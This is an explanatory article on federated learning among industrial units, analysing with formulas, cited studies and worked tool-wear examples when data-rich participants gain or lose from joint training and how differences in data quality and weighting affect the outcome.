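# Federated and Collaborative Learning Among Industrial Units: Incentives, Unequal Data and Whether Data-Rich Participants Gain

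## How organisations train a model together, and what each brings

In collaborative learning, several parties build a machine learning model together while each keeps its own data private. The best-known form is federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of their raw data. These methods attract interest because useful data are spread among many owners. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) lists privacy law, ownership and the difficulty of coordination among the reasons such data stay separate. A participant can be a single machine, a plant or a whole company. Participants rarely bring equal amounts of data, or equally good data, so they rarely gain equally. A participant that already has plentiful, accurate data may gain nothing, or may receive a worse model than it could have trained alone.

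Tool wear is a typical industrial case. A milling machine cuts metal with small inserts that wear down, and a worn insert can fail or spoil the part. A model that estimates wear from force, vibration and sound recordings lets the operator change the insert in time, but training one requires recordings of many tools, each followed from new to worn, and a single plant may have only a handful. Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, used a published dataset to simulate three plants, A, B and C, with records of three, two and two tools respectively. They compared the model each plant could train alone with one the three trained jointly.

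### One round of federated averaging

The three plants used federated averaging, the standard method. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it with mobile phones in mind. For three plants, one round runs like this:

1. A server sends every plant the current model, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters). In the first round these are arbitrary starting values.
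2. Each plant trains that model on its own recordings, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the prediction error. In the tool-wear experiment each plant went through its data five times per round.
3. Each plant sends the adjusted parameters back. The recordings stay in the plant.
4. The server averages the returned parameters and gives each plant a weight proportional to its number of samples. The average is the new joint model, and the next round starts from it.

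In symbols, with K participants,

w = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

where w_k stands for the parameters that participant k returns, n_k for its number of samples and n for the total. Suppose the plants hold 3,000, 2,000 and 2,000 samples, and one particular parameter comes back as 0.8 from A, 1.2 from B and 1.8 from C. Its new value is (3/7)·0.8 + (2/7)·1.2 + (2/7)·1.8 = 1.2. An unweighted average would have given about 1.27, so the weighting pulls the joint model towards A. If A held 95% of the samples, the joint model would end up close to the one A could train alone, and A would have little to lose by joining and probably little to gain. The formula also counts samples without regard to their worth, so a plant with a faulty sensor and a great many readings gets a large weight.

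Every round begins from a common model because averaging parameters may not work otherwise. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the two started from different random values, their average was a very bad model, but when they started from the same values, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than the better of the two. The rounds are repeated because averaging only once, after participants have finished training separately, can in the worst case produce a model no better than one participant's own, as earlier theoretical work cited by McMahan and colleagues showed.

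### A few organisations, or millions of phones

Much of the literature on federated learning is about phones, and its results do not always carry over to factories. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a standard survey, distinguishes "cross-device" training, with up to ten billion devices, from "cross-silo" training, typically with 2 to 100 organisations or data centres. A phone will probably take part in a given training task only once, and the server does not identify it. An organisation is identifiable and almost always available, and it can take part in every round. Legler, Hegiste and colleagues (2024), who study shared production in *Addressing Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, expect companies to have enough computing power and stable connections, and see the differences between participants' data as the main difficulty.

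The number of participants also changes the bargaining. One phone out of a million can drop out unnoticed, but if plant A leaves, the joint model loses three of its seven tools. A phone company can also set up the system by itself, whereas several organisations have to agree on it. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on training between organisations and found that adoption is still limited. All of the interviewees described projects that run under legal contracts. Most of those with a specific application came from healthcare or finance, so their experience may only partly apply to manufacturing.

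### What leaves the plant

The simplest way to cooperate is to pool the raw data and train one model on them. In the tool-wear experiment, pooling gave a slightly lower error than federated averaging. But companies are often unwilling to pool their data, because sensor recordings may reveal how a plant machines its parts, which materials it uses and how well its process runs. Legler and colleagues point out that the risk of a competitor learning how many machines a company has can be enough to keep it out.

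Sharing model updates avoids the transfer of raw data, but every participant must use the same model design because the server averages the parameters one by one. Sharing predictions removes that requirement. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants run their own models on the same unlabelled reference cases and send in their predictions, which the server combines into a consensus to train the joint model. With 5,000 reference recordings and ten fault types, a participant sends 50,000 numbers, whereas one that shares a model with ten million parameters sends ten million in every round. The drawback is that participants need a suitable reference set, and Freire and colleagues name industrial fault detection among the tasks for which no suitable public one exists. Of the 51 studies they reviewed, 77% used reference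 data that were at least partly artificial.

Participants can also exchange other things. In split learning, which Avent and colleagues describe, each participant runs only the first layers of a neural network and sends their output to a server that computes the rest. In *FedIFL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) diagnose faults in motor-driven systems by having each company upload a list of the fault types it has seen and a small generator that produces imitations of its processed signals. Another company can then train on imitations of a fault that has never occurred on its own machines.

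Model updates can leak information about the data behind them. In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026) warn that in fault diagnosis a server or an eavesdropper might learn from the updates that a site has unusually high failure rates. Losing competitive advantage in this way is one drawback of joining that a participant has to weigh against any gain in accuracy.

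### What makes a participant rich in data

A data-rich participant has more or better data than the others, so it can already train a good model alone. It matters whether the advantage is in quantity or quality.

Differences in the quantity of data are the easiest to see. Legler and colleagues mention that some companies have long records of past data while others have only just begun collecting it. But a sample count can overstate how much evidence a plant has. Khan and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 readings and labelled every window with the wear value of the whole cut. A plant that prepares its data this way can have a very large number of samples from only two tools.

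Data quality means how accurate, complete and consistent the measurements and labels are. Sensors in harsh surroundings produce noisy readings, records have gaps, and operators at different sites may label the same fault differently. For example, the raw tool-wear recordings included stretches in which the tool moved without touching the workpiece. When Khan and colleagues removed them, the average error of the model trained on pooled data fell from 26.24 to 16.40 micrometres, a larger improvement than any plant in their experiment except B got from joint training on sensor data.

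Participants also differ in which conditions their data cover, especially rare faults. A single user seldom has examples of every fault, as Wang and colleagues note, because companies cannot let machines run in a failed state just to record the signals, and experts must interpret the recordings that exist. Companies also work hard to avoid defects, so their records consist mostly of good parts. A small plant may therefore have the only recordings of a particular bearing failure, while a much larger plant has years of recordings, all of normal operation. Although the larger plant is data-rich by volume, it lacks the data to diagnose that failure, so it has good reason to want the small plant as a partner.

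Data quality is also different from heterogeneity, meaning real differences between participants' conditions, such as their machines, materials or tests. Two plants can both measure perfectly and still have data that differ. Khan and colleagues excluded four of the dataset's 17 tool sets because those tools had cut a different workpiece material. Actual plants cannot do this, so joint training probably works better in the experiment than it would in practice.

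### The gain from joining

Whether a participant should join depends on what it would have had otherwise. That alternative is its local model, the model it would get from its own data alone. The gain from joining is the difference between the two on the participant's own task:

gain of participant k = f_k(local model of k) − f_k(joint model)

Here f_k is the expected error on new cases from participant k's own operations. Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning*, call a joint model "appealing" to a participant if this error is below a threshold that the participant sets. The natural threshold is the error of the participant's local model. Because a model usually performs better on its training data than in use, the participant has to set aside some of its own recordings for the test. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021)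 expresses the same comparison as a ratio, the "federation gain", which is the lowest error achievable from local data divided by the error of the federated model. A value above one favours joining.

For a company with many sites, the local model is the best one it can build from all its sites. Legler and colleagues give the example of a customer with 100 identical machines, 20 of them in one hall. Such a company can first run federated learning among its own machines, and an outside partner has to improve on the resulting model.

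The tool-wear results show why the choice of baseline matters so much. They are average errors in micrometres, on three tools that no plant had trained on:

| Model | From sensor recordings | From images of the cutting edge |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A alone (three tools) | 19.21 | 29.97 |
| Plant B alone (two tools) | 33.28 | 35.68 |
| Plant C alone (two tools) | 27.58 | 52.69 |
| Federated averaging, all three | 17.90 | 18.73 |
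| Pooled raw data | 16.40 | 18.06 |

Joint training on the sensor recordings gives an error of 17.90 micrometres, a third below the three local models' mean of 26.69 but only 1.31 (about 7%) below plant A's own 19.21. With three test tools and a single division of the training tools, a difference that small could easily be chance. On adhesion, a type of wear where material sticks to the cutting edge, the joint sensor model did worse than all three local ones (70.75 against 56.26 for A), though there were few such samples. On images from the same three tools, joint training cuts A's error by more than a third, from 29.97 to 18.73. A participant can thus have plenty of data for one kind of model and too little for another.

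Khan and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a federated system justifies its added complexity. That seems right for plants B and C. It also holds for plant A if the plant works from images, but the case is weak if it works from sensor recordings. The researchers tested every model on the same three tools rather than on each plant's own production, so their results only approximate the gain from joining.

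Average accuracy can hide thousands of participants who would have done better training alone. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, trained a model to predict the next word in the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, then tested it on each user's own later posts. For 7,377 users, about 9%, the joint model was less accurate than one they could have trained alone. Accuracy on a test set pooled from all users does not reveal this, because a user with unusual habits contributes only a tiny part of it. In a second experiment, on images divided among 100 artificial participants, only one did better alone, which Yu and colleagues attributed to those participants being less diverse. The Reddit data came from people typing, not from machines, and these figures do not show how many factories would lose.

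Organisations often use another baseline, pooled training. A platform developer told Kuo and colleagues that clients want federated training to match pooled training even where they could never pool their data, and called this "slightly annoying". The comparison is useful for measuring how much the federated method loses, but it does not help a plant decide whether to join, since pooling was never possible.

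### One model for everyone

In standard federated averaging, every participant receives the same final model. Participants with the least or worst data tend to gain most, as Kuo and colleagues heard in their interviews, and a participant whose local model is already good has the least room to improve. Avent and colleagues add that business competitors may worry about free-riding, where rivals contribute less but receive the same model. They also ask whether a single global model is "even the right goal", since anyone able to take part in federated learning can also train a model locally.

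Existing networks mostly avoid unequal partnerships. According to Kuo and colleagues, they require roughly equal contributions from all members and share the final model with everyone, so collaborations tend to form among organisations of similar size. This excludes many of the small plants that need help most, and it gives no guidance to a data-rich company deciding whether to share with partners that have less data or train alone. Whether that company gains from sharing depends first on how much error the others' data can still remove from an already good model, and how much error they add because the others' machines are different.

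## When more data from others helps a participant that already has plenty

Other participants' data average out random measurement errors but also pull the model towards conditions on other machines. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) combines both effects in one formula that can be worked out by hand. Its participants hold different numbers of samples, but the samples are equally noisy on average, so a data-rich participant here is one with more samples.

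### The pooling formula

Suppose several plants each want to estimate the average life of a cutting insert on their own machines. Plant j measures the lifetimes of n_j inserts and takes the mean. Individual lifetimes vary around the plant's true average with variance s². The true averages vary around a common value with variance b², because materials or machine condition differ between plants. No plant knows whether its own true average is unusual.

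If plant j works alone, its expected squared error is

s²/n_j

If the plants pool their estimates as in federated averaging, plant i's mean gets the weight n_i/N, where N is the total number of samples. The joint estimate then misses plant j's true average for two reasons:

- Noise. Plant i's mean has variance s²/n_i, and with its weight it contributes (n_i/N)²·s²/n_i = s²·n_i/N². Over all plants this adds up to s²/N.
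- Mismatch. Even with perfect measurements, the joint estimate would be a weighted average of all the true values instead of plant j's own. The difference contains every other plant's true value with weight n_i/N, and plant j's own with weight −(N − n_j)/N. Each true value varies independently with variance b², so the squared weights add up.

Together they give

error of j in the pool = s²/N + b²·[Σ_{i≠j} n_i² + (N − n_j)²]/N²

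The noise term shrinks with every added sample. The mismatch term grows with the share of the pooled data that comes from others, so it is smaller for a participant that supplies most of the data.

### Three plants with 40, 10 and 10 samples

With s² = 10, a single insert's lifetime typically differs from the plant's average by about three hours. When all three plants pool their data, the noise term is 10/60 = 0.167 for each of them. The factor on b² is (10² + 10² + 20²)/60² = 1/6 for the large plant and (40² + 10² + 50²)/60² = 7/6 for a small one. The same variation between plants adds seven times as much to a small plant's expected squared error as to the large plant's.

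| Arrangement | Large plant (40 samples) | Each small plant (10 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant alone | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| All three pool, b² = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.458 |
| Only the small plants pool, b² = 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| All three pool, b² = 0.6 | 0.267 | 0.867 |
| Only the small plants pool, b² = 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.800 |

When b² is 0.25, all three plants gain, and the small ones cut their error by more than half. When b² is 0.6, the large plant loses by joining. The small plants still do better in the pool of three than alone, but they would do best as a pair.

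The large plant breaks even at b² = 0.5, and at the same value the small plants neither gain nor lose from its joining. These thresholds coincide because, as Donahue and Kleinberg (2021) proved in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, a participant gains from joining a group exactly when its joining lowers the total error of everyone involved, with each participant's error weighted by its number of samples. Under the pooling formula, a newcomer that brings a share p of the data receives a share 1 − p of the improvement, and the group receives the rest. The large plant brings two thirds of the samples, so it gets one third of the improvement. Any loss is divided in the same way. Under size-weighted averaging, a large plant that would lose by joining would therefore not help the group as a whole, although single members may still benefit.

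These errors are averages over the true values the plants might have, so the result for a single plant can differ. If the small plants' combined true average is more than about 0.87 hours from the large plant's, joining increases the large plant's error. With b² = 0.25 and bell-shaped variation between plants, this happens in roughly one case in six, even though joining reduces the error on average.

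### Two participants, and a limit on the gain

With only two participants, holding n and m samples, the reductions in error are

- for the participant with n samples: m/(nN)·(s² − 2b²·nm/N)
- for the participant with m samples: n/(mN)·(s² − 2b²·nm/N)

The bracket is the same in both lines, so both gain or both lose. They gain when

b² < s²N/(2nm)

The right-hand side is the average of the two local errors, s²/n and s²/m. For plants with 40 and 10 samples it is (0.25 + 1.0)/2 = 0.625. At b² = 0.25, the large plant's error falls from 0.25 to 0.22 and the small plant's from 1.0 to 0.52, so the small plant gains (n/m)² = 16 times as much. When b² exceeds 0.625, both plants lose, and the small one loses 16 times as much.

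This condition looks generous to a data-rich participant. A company with a million samples will gain from a partner with ten unless b² is larger than about half the partner's local error. But the gain is minute, because ten samples barely move the joint estimate. More partners do not help much either. Let x be the others' share of all samples. The data-rich participant's pooled error is then at least

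(s²/n)·(1 − x) + b²x²

whatever the number of partners and however they divide their samples. The expression is smallest when x = s²/(2nb²), and there it lies below the local error by the fraction s²/(4nb²). (This holds once n exceeds s²/(2b²); a smaller participant can gain more.) With s² = 10 and b² = 0.25, a plant with 40 samples can cut its error by at most 25%. With 400 samples the limit is 2.5%, and with 4,000 it is 0.25%. So unless the others' conditions are nearly identical to its own, a participant with very many samples has almost nothing to gain from a single common model. That is a strong result, but it assumes that every sample of the participant's own data is equally useful for its task.

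### Which groups hold together

The ratio s²/b² is the number of samples at which a participant's local error equals the variance between participants. If M participants hold n samples each, the pooled error is a mixture of the two:

(1/M)·(s²/n) + ((M − 1)/M)·b²

Everyone gains from a larger group as long as n is below s²/b², and everyone loses above it. Donahue and Kleinberg use this threshold to work out which arrangements are "core stable", meaning that no set of participants could all do better by leaving to form their own group. The group of everyone is core stable when nobody has more than s²/b² samples, but when everybody has more, the only core-stable arrangement is for each to train alone.

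The mixed case, where the large plant is above the threshold and the small plants are below it, is the one that matters to a data-rich participant. It arises at b² = 0.6, where the threshold is about 17 samples. Pooling with just one small plant would lower the large plant's error slightly, from 0.250 to 0.248. But the small plant's error would then be 0.968, compared with 0.800 if it pooled with the other small plant, so the small plants pair up and the large one stays alone. Donahue and Kleinberg give a similar example with participants holding 5, 5 and 25 samples, where the only stable arrangement is for the two small participants to pool and the large one to stay alone.

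Small participants do not always prefer each other. In an example from Donahue and Kleinberg's 2021 paper, three participants have 1, 8 and 15 samples, with s² = 10 and b² = 1. The total error, summed over samples, is lowest when the two smaller participants pool. But the participant with a single sample has a lower error with the largest participant (2.38) than with the middle one (2.69), and the largest accepts because its own error falls by 5%, from 0.667 to 0.633. This leaves the middle participant alone, with an error of 1.25 instead of 1.14. The data-rich participant gains by taking the middle one's partner, and the total error rises by less than half a percent. Other stable arrangements can be worse than this, but their total error is never more than nine times the minimum.

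The same paper proves that if one member of a group would rather train alone, so would every larger member, so a group loses its largest contributors first. It also shows that adding participants to a group from smallest to largest, and stopping at the first one that would do better alone, gives the arrangement with the lowest total error.

Joint training also narrows the lead of the participant with the most data, even when it lowers that participant's error. When each plant trains alone, the large plant has a quarter of a small plant's error because it has four times the samples. In the pool with b² = 0.25, it has a bit less than half. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, show that if every member of a group prefers to stay, the ratio of a small member's error to a large member's error is at most the ratio of the large member's sample count to the small member's.

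### Models with many parameters

Real models estimate many numbers, so a plant needs more samples to be data-rich. The formulas for mean estimation extend to linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of D inputs. With normally distributed inputs, the local error is s²·D/(n − D − 1). A plant with 40 samples has an error of 0.025·s² when it estimates one average, but 3.3·s² when it fits 30 coefficients. When samples greatly outnumber coefficients, the results about groups carry over to regression unchanged.

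*A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* treats a broader class of models and measures joining by the federation gain, the ratio of the local error to the federated one. Let d be the number of parameters, and let Γ be the largest distance between the true parameters of any two participants. For a participant with at least d samples, up to constant factors, the federation gain exceeds one if

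Γ ≤ s·√(d/n_j)

Squaring both sides gives Γ² ≤ s²d/n_j. The right-hand side is the local error of a model with d parameters, so, as in the lifetime example, the condition requires the mismatch to stay below the error the participant already has. The tolerated distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a participant with four times the data tolerates half the distance. Participants with fewer than d samples can tolerate far more, because they cannot estimate all the parameters alone. The theorem guarantees a gain under this condition but does not prove a loss when the condition fails.

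A simulation in the same paper found thresholds close to the predicted ones. It had 20 participants, half with 50 samples and half with 500, and a model with 100 parameters. The federation gain fell below one at Γ ≈ 0.3 for a data-rich participant (predicted 0.22) and at about 7.5 for a data-scarce one (predicted about 7). The data-rich participant's threshold distance was therefore about one twenty-fifth of the data-scarce participant's.

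In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove that, even when participants differ moderately, no method can beat the better of federated averaging and purely local training by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that participants have similar numbers of samples and that losses are smooth and strongly convex, which excludes neural networks. Federated averaging achieves the best possible rate if the variation between participants is below roughly one divided by the number of samples each holds, and local training does so above that. A constant factor can still matter a great deal in a factory, because the large plant's whole gain in the example, from 0.250 to 0.208, is a factor of 1.2. The paper's practical advice is sensible. A participant can train both models, test them on its own held-out data and keep the better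 one, without knowing how different the others are.

### Large and atypical

In Donahue and Kleinberg's model no participant knows whether it is unusual. A factory often does know, for instance because it is the only one that machines titanium. Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, compare upper limits on the error for a participant k in this position. With size-weighted averaging, and with the constants collected in A, the limits have the form

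- alone: A/n_k
- in the federation: A/N + 2·(distance between k's data and the average of everyone's data)

They conclude that federated learning discourages atypical participants with large datasets, since these save little noise and pay for the distance. The conclusion needs some care, because a participant with most of the data is itself most of the average, and this reduces its distance. In fact its share cancels out. If D_k is the distance between k's data and everyone else's, both the saving and the penalty are proportional to the others' share, and the federation has the lower limit when

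D_k < A/(2n_k)

The participant's number of samples matters, not whether it dominates the group. A large company with unusual data has reason to stay out of even a much larger federation.

The evidence for this is weaker than the formula suggests. Both expressions are upper limits, so the actual errors could rank the other way, as Zhang and colleagues note. Their simulation has two participants, with 50 and 400 samples, and tracks the smaller one, which does best alone when the two differ strongly. This supports the claim about atypical participants but does not test the claim about large ones.

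### Conditions a participant has rarely seen

All the results so far assume that every sample is equally informative, which is wrong for a plant with plenty of ordinary recordings but few of a rare condition.

In the lifetime example with b² = 0.6, the large plant loses by joining. Suppose that the plants also cut a hard alloy from time to time, and that the large plant has measured two inserts on it while one of the small plants has measured ten. If the model keeps a separate estimate for each material, the pooling formula applies to each one separately. On the alloy, the large plant's local error is 10/2 = 5.0, and the joint error is 10/12 + 2·0.6·(10/12)² = 1.67. If the alloy makes up 1% of the large plant's work, joining lowers its average error by 0.01 × 3.33 = 0.033 on the alloy and raises it by 0.99 × 0.017 = 0.017 on everything else. The large plant therefore gains overall, although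 it has four times as many samples as its partner on ordinary steel and loses on that material.

Another simulation in *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* shows the effect on a larger scale. The 20 participants all followed the same true relationship, but each one's data covered only some of the problem's 100 dimensions. When each covered few, even the combined data left gaps and joining helped little. The gain rose sharply between about 16 and 23 dimensions per participant, when the group together began to cover all 100. Beyond that range, the gain levelled off at a high value for participants with 50 samples but fell quickly for those with 500, because they could learn the relationship alone as their own data approached full coverage. In this setting, a data-rich participant's gain thus depends mostly on how much of the problem its own data leaves uncovered.

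Training both models and keeping the better one also works less well for rare conditions. The large plant has only two measurements on the alloy, so setting one aside as a test would tell it almost nothing about which model is better for that alloy. A test set of ordinary production will favour the local model. The plant would need test cases from elsewhere, or would have to decide on engineering grounds that its partner's alloy data are relevant.

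### From formulas to neural networks

Most industrial models are neural networks, and no exact formula gives their error when participants train together. Three findings suggest that the trade-off between noise and mismatch still applies to them, although its exact numbers do not.

Very wide neural networks behave approximately like the models in the non-parametric analysis, so its results apply to them in certain regimes. The error of many learning methods has also been observed to fall with the number of samples according to a power law, which Donahue and Kleinberg take as a sign that formulas like theirs may apply more widely. The benefit of extra data depends on the power. If the error falls in proportion to 1/n, going from 40 to 60 samples removes a third of it. If it falls in proportion to 1/√n, the same step removes 18%. When error falls more slowly, a data-rich participant has more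 of it left to remove, but each extra sample removes a smaller share.

*Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel, 2026) tests most directly whether data-rich participants gain from joint training. It trained small neural networks for 20 participants and used the predictions to make decisions, such as which items to select within a budget. In some runs, half of the participants had a tenth as many samples as the rest. As differences between participants grew, local training overtook joint training sooner for the data-rich than for the data-poor. When each participant could blend its local model with the joint model, the data-rich gave the joint model an average weight of 0.43, compared with 0.67 for the data-poor.

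The gains were uneven, though. In the budget problem, the median loss from imperfect decisions was lower with the joint model than with local models (0.65% against 1.10%), but the mean was higher (1.37% against 1.21%), and so was the worst case (11.7% against 6.3%). This is partly because, when two options are almost equally good, a tiny difference between participants can reverse the right choice, and a common model then picks wrongly for one of them. Joint training was much more robust where the best decision changes smoothly with the prediction. Two plants with nearly identical machines may therefore still be poor partners if they use the model to choose between sharply different actions.

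Averaging neural networks brings a further loss of accuracy that the pooling formula leaves out. For a simple mean, the way a fixed set of samples is divided makes no difference, since the weighted average of the plants' means is the mean of all the samples. Wallach, Siler and Deng (2025), in *The More is not the Merrier*, divided 50,000 training images evenly at random, so there was no mismatch by design, and found that accuracy was about 30% lower with 100 participants than with five. They used a single small network and 50 rounds of training, and the earlier studies they list give conflicting results on whether accuracy falls or rises with the number of participants. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) also reports lower accuracy when more participants share the same data, in experiments that add noise for privacy. For a data-rich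 participant, 10,000 samples scattered over a hundred small partners are therefore probably worth less than 10,000 samples from one.

Unequal amounts of data across participants can help the joint model. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026) compared groups with the same total amount of data and found that one large site with several small ones learned better than sites of equal size, particularly when the total was small. The suggested explanation is that the large site's better model guides the others during training. That makes a large participant valuable to a group, but this comparison between groups does not show that the large site did better than it would have alone.

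## When data differ in quality

In the pooling formula, every sample has the same noise variance s². In practice, one plant may examine its tools under a microscope while another relies on an operator's eye, yet federated averaging weights each plant only by its number of samples. A plant that is data-rich because of accurate measurement rather than sample count can therefore lose by joining, even when its partner's machines are identical.

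### A clean plant and a noisy one

Suppose two plants estimate the average life of the same cutting insert and have the same true average, so that b² = 0. The clean plant has 50 lifetimes with s² = 10. The noisy plant has 150 lifetimes, but its operators judge by eye when an insert is worn out, and s² is 90. Alone, the plants have expected squared errors of 10/50 = 0.20 and 90/150 = 0.60. If w is the weight of the noisy plant in the joint estimate, the joint error is

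(1 − w)²·0.20 + w²·0.60

| Weighting | Weight of the noisy plant | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| By number of samples | 3/4 | 0.35 |
| Equal | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| By precision | 1/4 | 0.15 |

With size weighting, the noisy plant's error falls from 0.60 to 0.35 and the clean plant's rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The plants differ only in measurement quality, so the weights alone cause the increase in the clean plant's error.

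Weighting each participant by its precision, n/s², avoids this problem. The precision is 50/10 = 5 for the clean plant and 150/90 = 1.67 for the noisy one, so their weights are 3/4 and 1/4, the reverse of the size weights. One noisy sample counts as much as a ninth of a clean one, so the noisy plant's 150 samples are equivalent to 16.7 clean ones. The combined error is 10/66.7 = 0.15, which is lower than either plant's error alone. Because precisions add up, a partner with the same true average can never raise the error under these weights, however noisy its data are. In federated averaging, the server would replace n_k in the weights with n_k/s_k².

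With size weighting, a clean plant with n samples gains from a partner with m samples only if

(partner's s²)/(own s²) < 2 + m/n

A plant therefore always gains from a partner whose noise variance is at most twice its own. In the example the ratio is 9, and the noisy plant would need more than 350 samples before the clean plant gained. A small noisy partner can increase the error more than a large one. With 39 samples instead of 150, the noisy plant would raise the clean plant's error to 0.51, because it would have substantial weight but too few samples to average out its own noise.

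The weights need not be exact. The clean plant gains whenever the noisy plant's weight is below 1/2, which is twice the ideal weight. If the server estimates the noisy plant's variance as 35 when it is really 90, the clean plant still gains slightly. The gain disappears if the estimate falls to 30.

Precision weighting does not remove the mismatch between plants whose true averages differ. Under this weighting, two plants both gain if b² is below the average of their local errors, which is 0.40 here. The same condition applies to two equally noisy plants. At b² = 0.25, the clean plant's error falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and the noisy plant's from 0.60 to 0.43.

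### Errors that more samples do not remove

The noise in the example averages out because it is random and affects only the quantity the plants are estimating. Many industrial data faults do not meet both conditions.

A systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction. Suppose the second plant now measures as precisely as the clean one, with s² = 10, but replaces its inserts at a lower wear limit and so records lifetimes that are one hour too short. Nothing in its noise variance reveals this, so precision weighting treats its samples as equal to the clean plant's. The clean plant, with its 50 samples and local error of 0.20, then gets:

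| Samples of the second plant | Error from noise | Error from the offset | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.194 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| 150 | 0.050 | 0.563 | 0.613 |
| 1,500 | 0.006 | 0.937 | 0.943 |

More samples from the second plant make the joint estimate worse, because they increase its weight while the offset stays the same. The clean plant loses by collaborating as soon as its partner has 13 samples, and as that number grows, the error approaches 1, the square of the offset. Independent offsets average out over many participants. If nine equally weighted plants have gauges that are typically off by an hour in random directions, the joint offset is typically a third of an hour. If all nine follow the same faulty labelling guideline, the whole offset remains.

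The effect of a systematic error also depends on whether it lies in the model's inputs or its labels. A force sensor that always reads 10% too high does little harm to a local model, since the plant trains and uses the model with the same sensor. In joint training, it acts like a difference between machines. An error in the labels is harder to notice. If a plant records wear values 10% too high, its local model predicts too much wear but still passes the test, because the held-out data contain the same error. A more accurate joint model would appear worse to this plant, which might then leave the partners who could have corrected its error.

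Even random noise does not always average out. Noise in an input flattens the relationship that the model learns. Suppose wear rises by one micrometre per newton of cutting force, the force has a variance of 4, and the sensor adds noise with a variance of 1. A linear fit will then find a slope of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, however many samples there are. That is the best slope for a plant with this sensor, but a plant with a precise sensor needs a slope of 1, so the average of the two slopes is wrong for both plants. Random labelling mistakes similarly distort rare classes. If 1% of parts are defective and an inspector mislabels 5% of all parts at random, 5.9% of parts are labelled defective, and more than four fifths of those are good.

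Gaps in a plant's recordings do harm when a sensor cuts out under heavy load, because the recordings then lack the conditions in which tools fail. Gaps that occur at random only leave the plant with fewer samples.

A whole variable may also be missing. Suppose hard material raises both the spindle load and the scrap rate, and one plant does not record hardness. That plant will find that load and scrap rise together, although reducing the load would not reduce scrap. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Horizontal and Vertical Federated Causal Structure Learning via Higher-order Cumulants*, point out that variables missing at one site create such spurious links and that combining the sites' results passes the errors on. Since all participants must use the same model design, a plant with unusually complete records has to leave out the variables its partners lack or accept their guesses at the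 missing values. If hardness matters enough, that plant's local model can be better than any the group can train.

Inconsistent formats are the easiest fault to repair if someone notices them before training. If one plant records force in newtons and finds a slope of 0.2 micrometres per newton, a plant that uses kilonewtons will find 200 for the same relationship. The unweighted average, 100.1, is about 500 times too large for the first plant and about half the correct value for the second. An agreed conversion removes the error. *Federated causal discovery in medicine* (Rocchi, Scutari and colleagues, 2026) reports that common data models, which fix the names, units and structure of records in advance, have helped medical institutions work together.

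Plants that prepare their data separately can create new inconsistencies. If each plant rescales its force readings to average zero, a force of 400 newtons at a lightly loaded plant and one of 600 at a heavily loaded plant may both become zero, and the joint model can no longer learn that the higher force wears tools faster. Sabella (2026), in *Learning from Quality, Not for It*, proposes that participants exchange summary statistics and adjust their preparation together, correcting differences of scale or measurement procedure and keeping those that reflect real conditions. This is the right distinction, but the statistics alone are often not enough to make it, since a high average force can come from a hard material or a badly calibrated sensor.

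### Judging quality without seeing the data

The server needs an estimate of each plant's data quality, but it never sees the recordings. If plants report truthfully, the simplest method is for each to calculate the scatter of its own lifetimes and send it with its estimate. But scatter mixes measurement noise with real variety. A plant that machines ten materials has more scatter than a plant that machines one, so precision weighting would give it less influence per sample, although its data cover more conditions. Scatter also does not reveal an offset.

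Measuring the same objects in several places solves both problems. If the plants pass ten worn inserts around and each measures all of them, the material and the wear are the same for everyone, so any differences come from the measurements. Laboratories compare their instruments this way. The exchange takes some time and shipping, and it works only for measurement and labelling faults that show up on a sample object.

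A plant can also test the joint model on recordings it has held back, but this makes moderate differences in quality hard to detect. In the example with 150 noisy samples, size weighting raises the clean plant's error by 0.15, while single lifetimes scatter with a variance of 10. The plant would need roughly 3,200 test inserts for a difference of 0.15 to exceed two standard errors, and it has only 50 lifetimes in total. Training both models and keeping the better one can therefore fail for ordinary production as well as for rare conditions. Gross faults are much easier to find. If the partner's lifetimes were wrong by five hours, the plant could typically detect this with about a dozen test inserts.

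Alternatively, the server can test every plant's update on one reference set and give higher weights to updates that score well. The reference set determines which data count as good. If it consists of recordings from machining steel, a plant that machines titanium will score badly even if its measurements are perfect.

Loss-based weights require no reference set. The server, or the training procedure at each plant, gives less weight to data on which the model's error stays high. Sabella lists several methods of this type, including one in which two networks train side by side and each selects the samples with small errors for the other. These methods can remove many mislabelled cases, but correct recordings of an unusual fault also produce large errors at first because the model has not yet learned them. Conversely, a gauge stuck at one value produces labels that any model can predict perfectly,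 so the worst data in the group may have the smallest loss.

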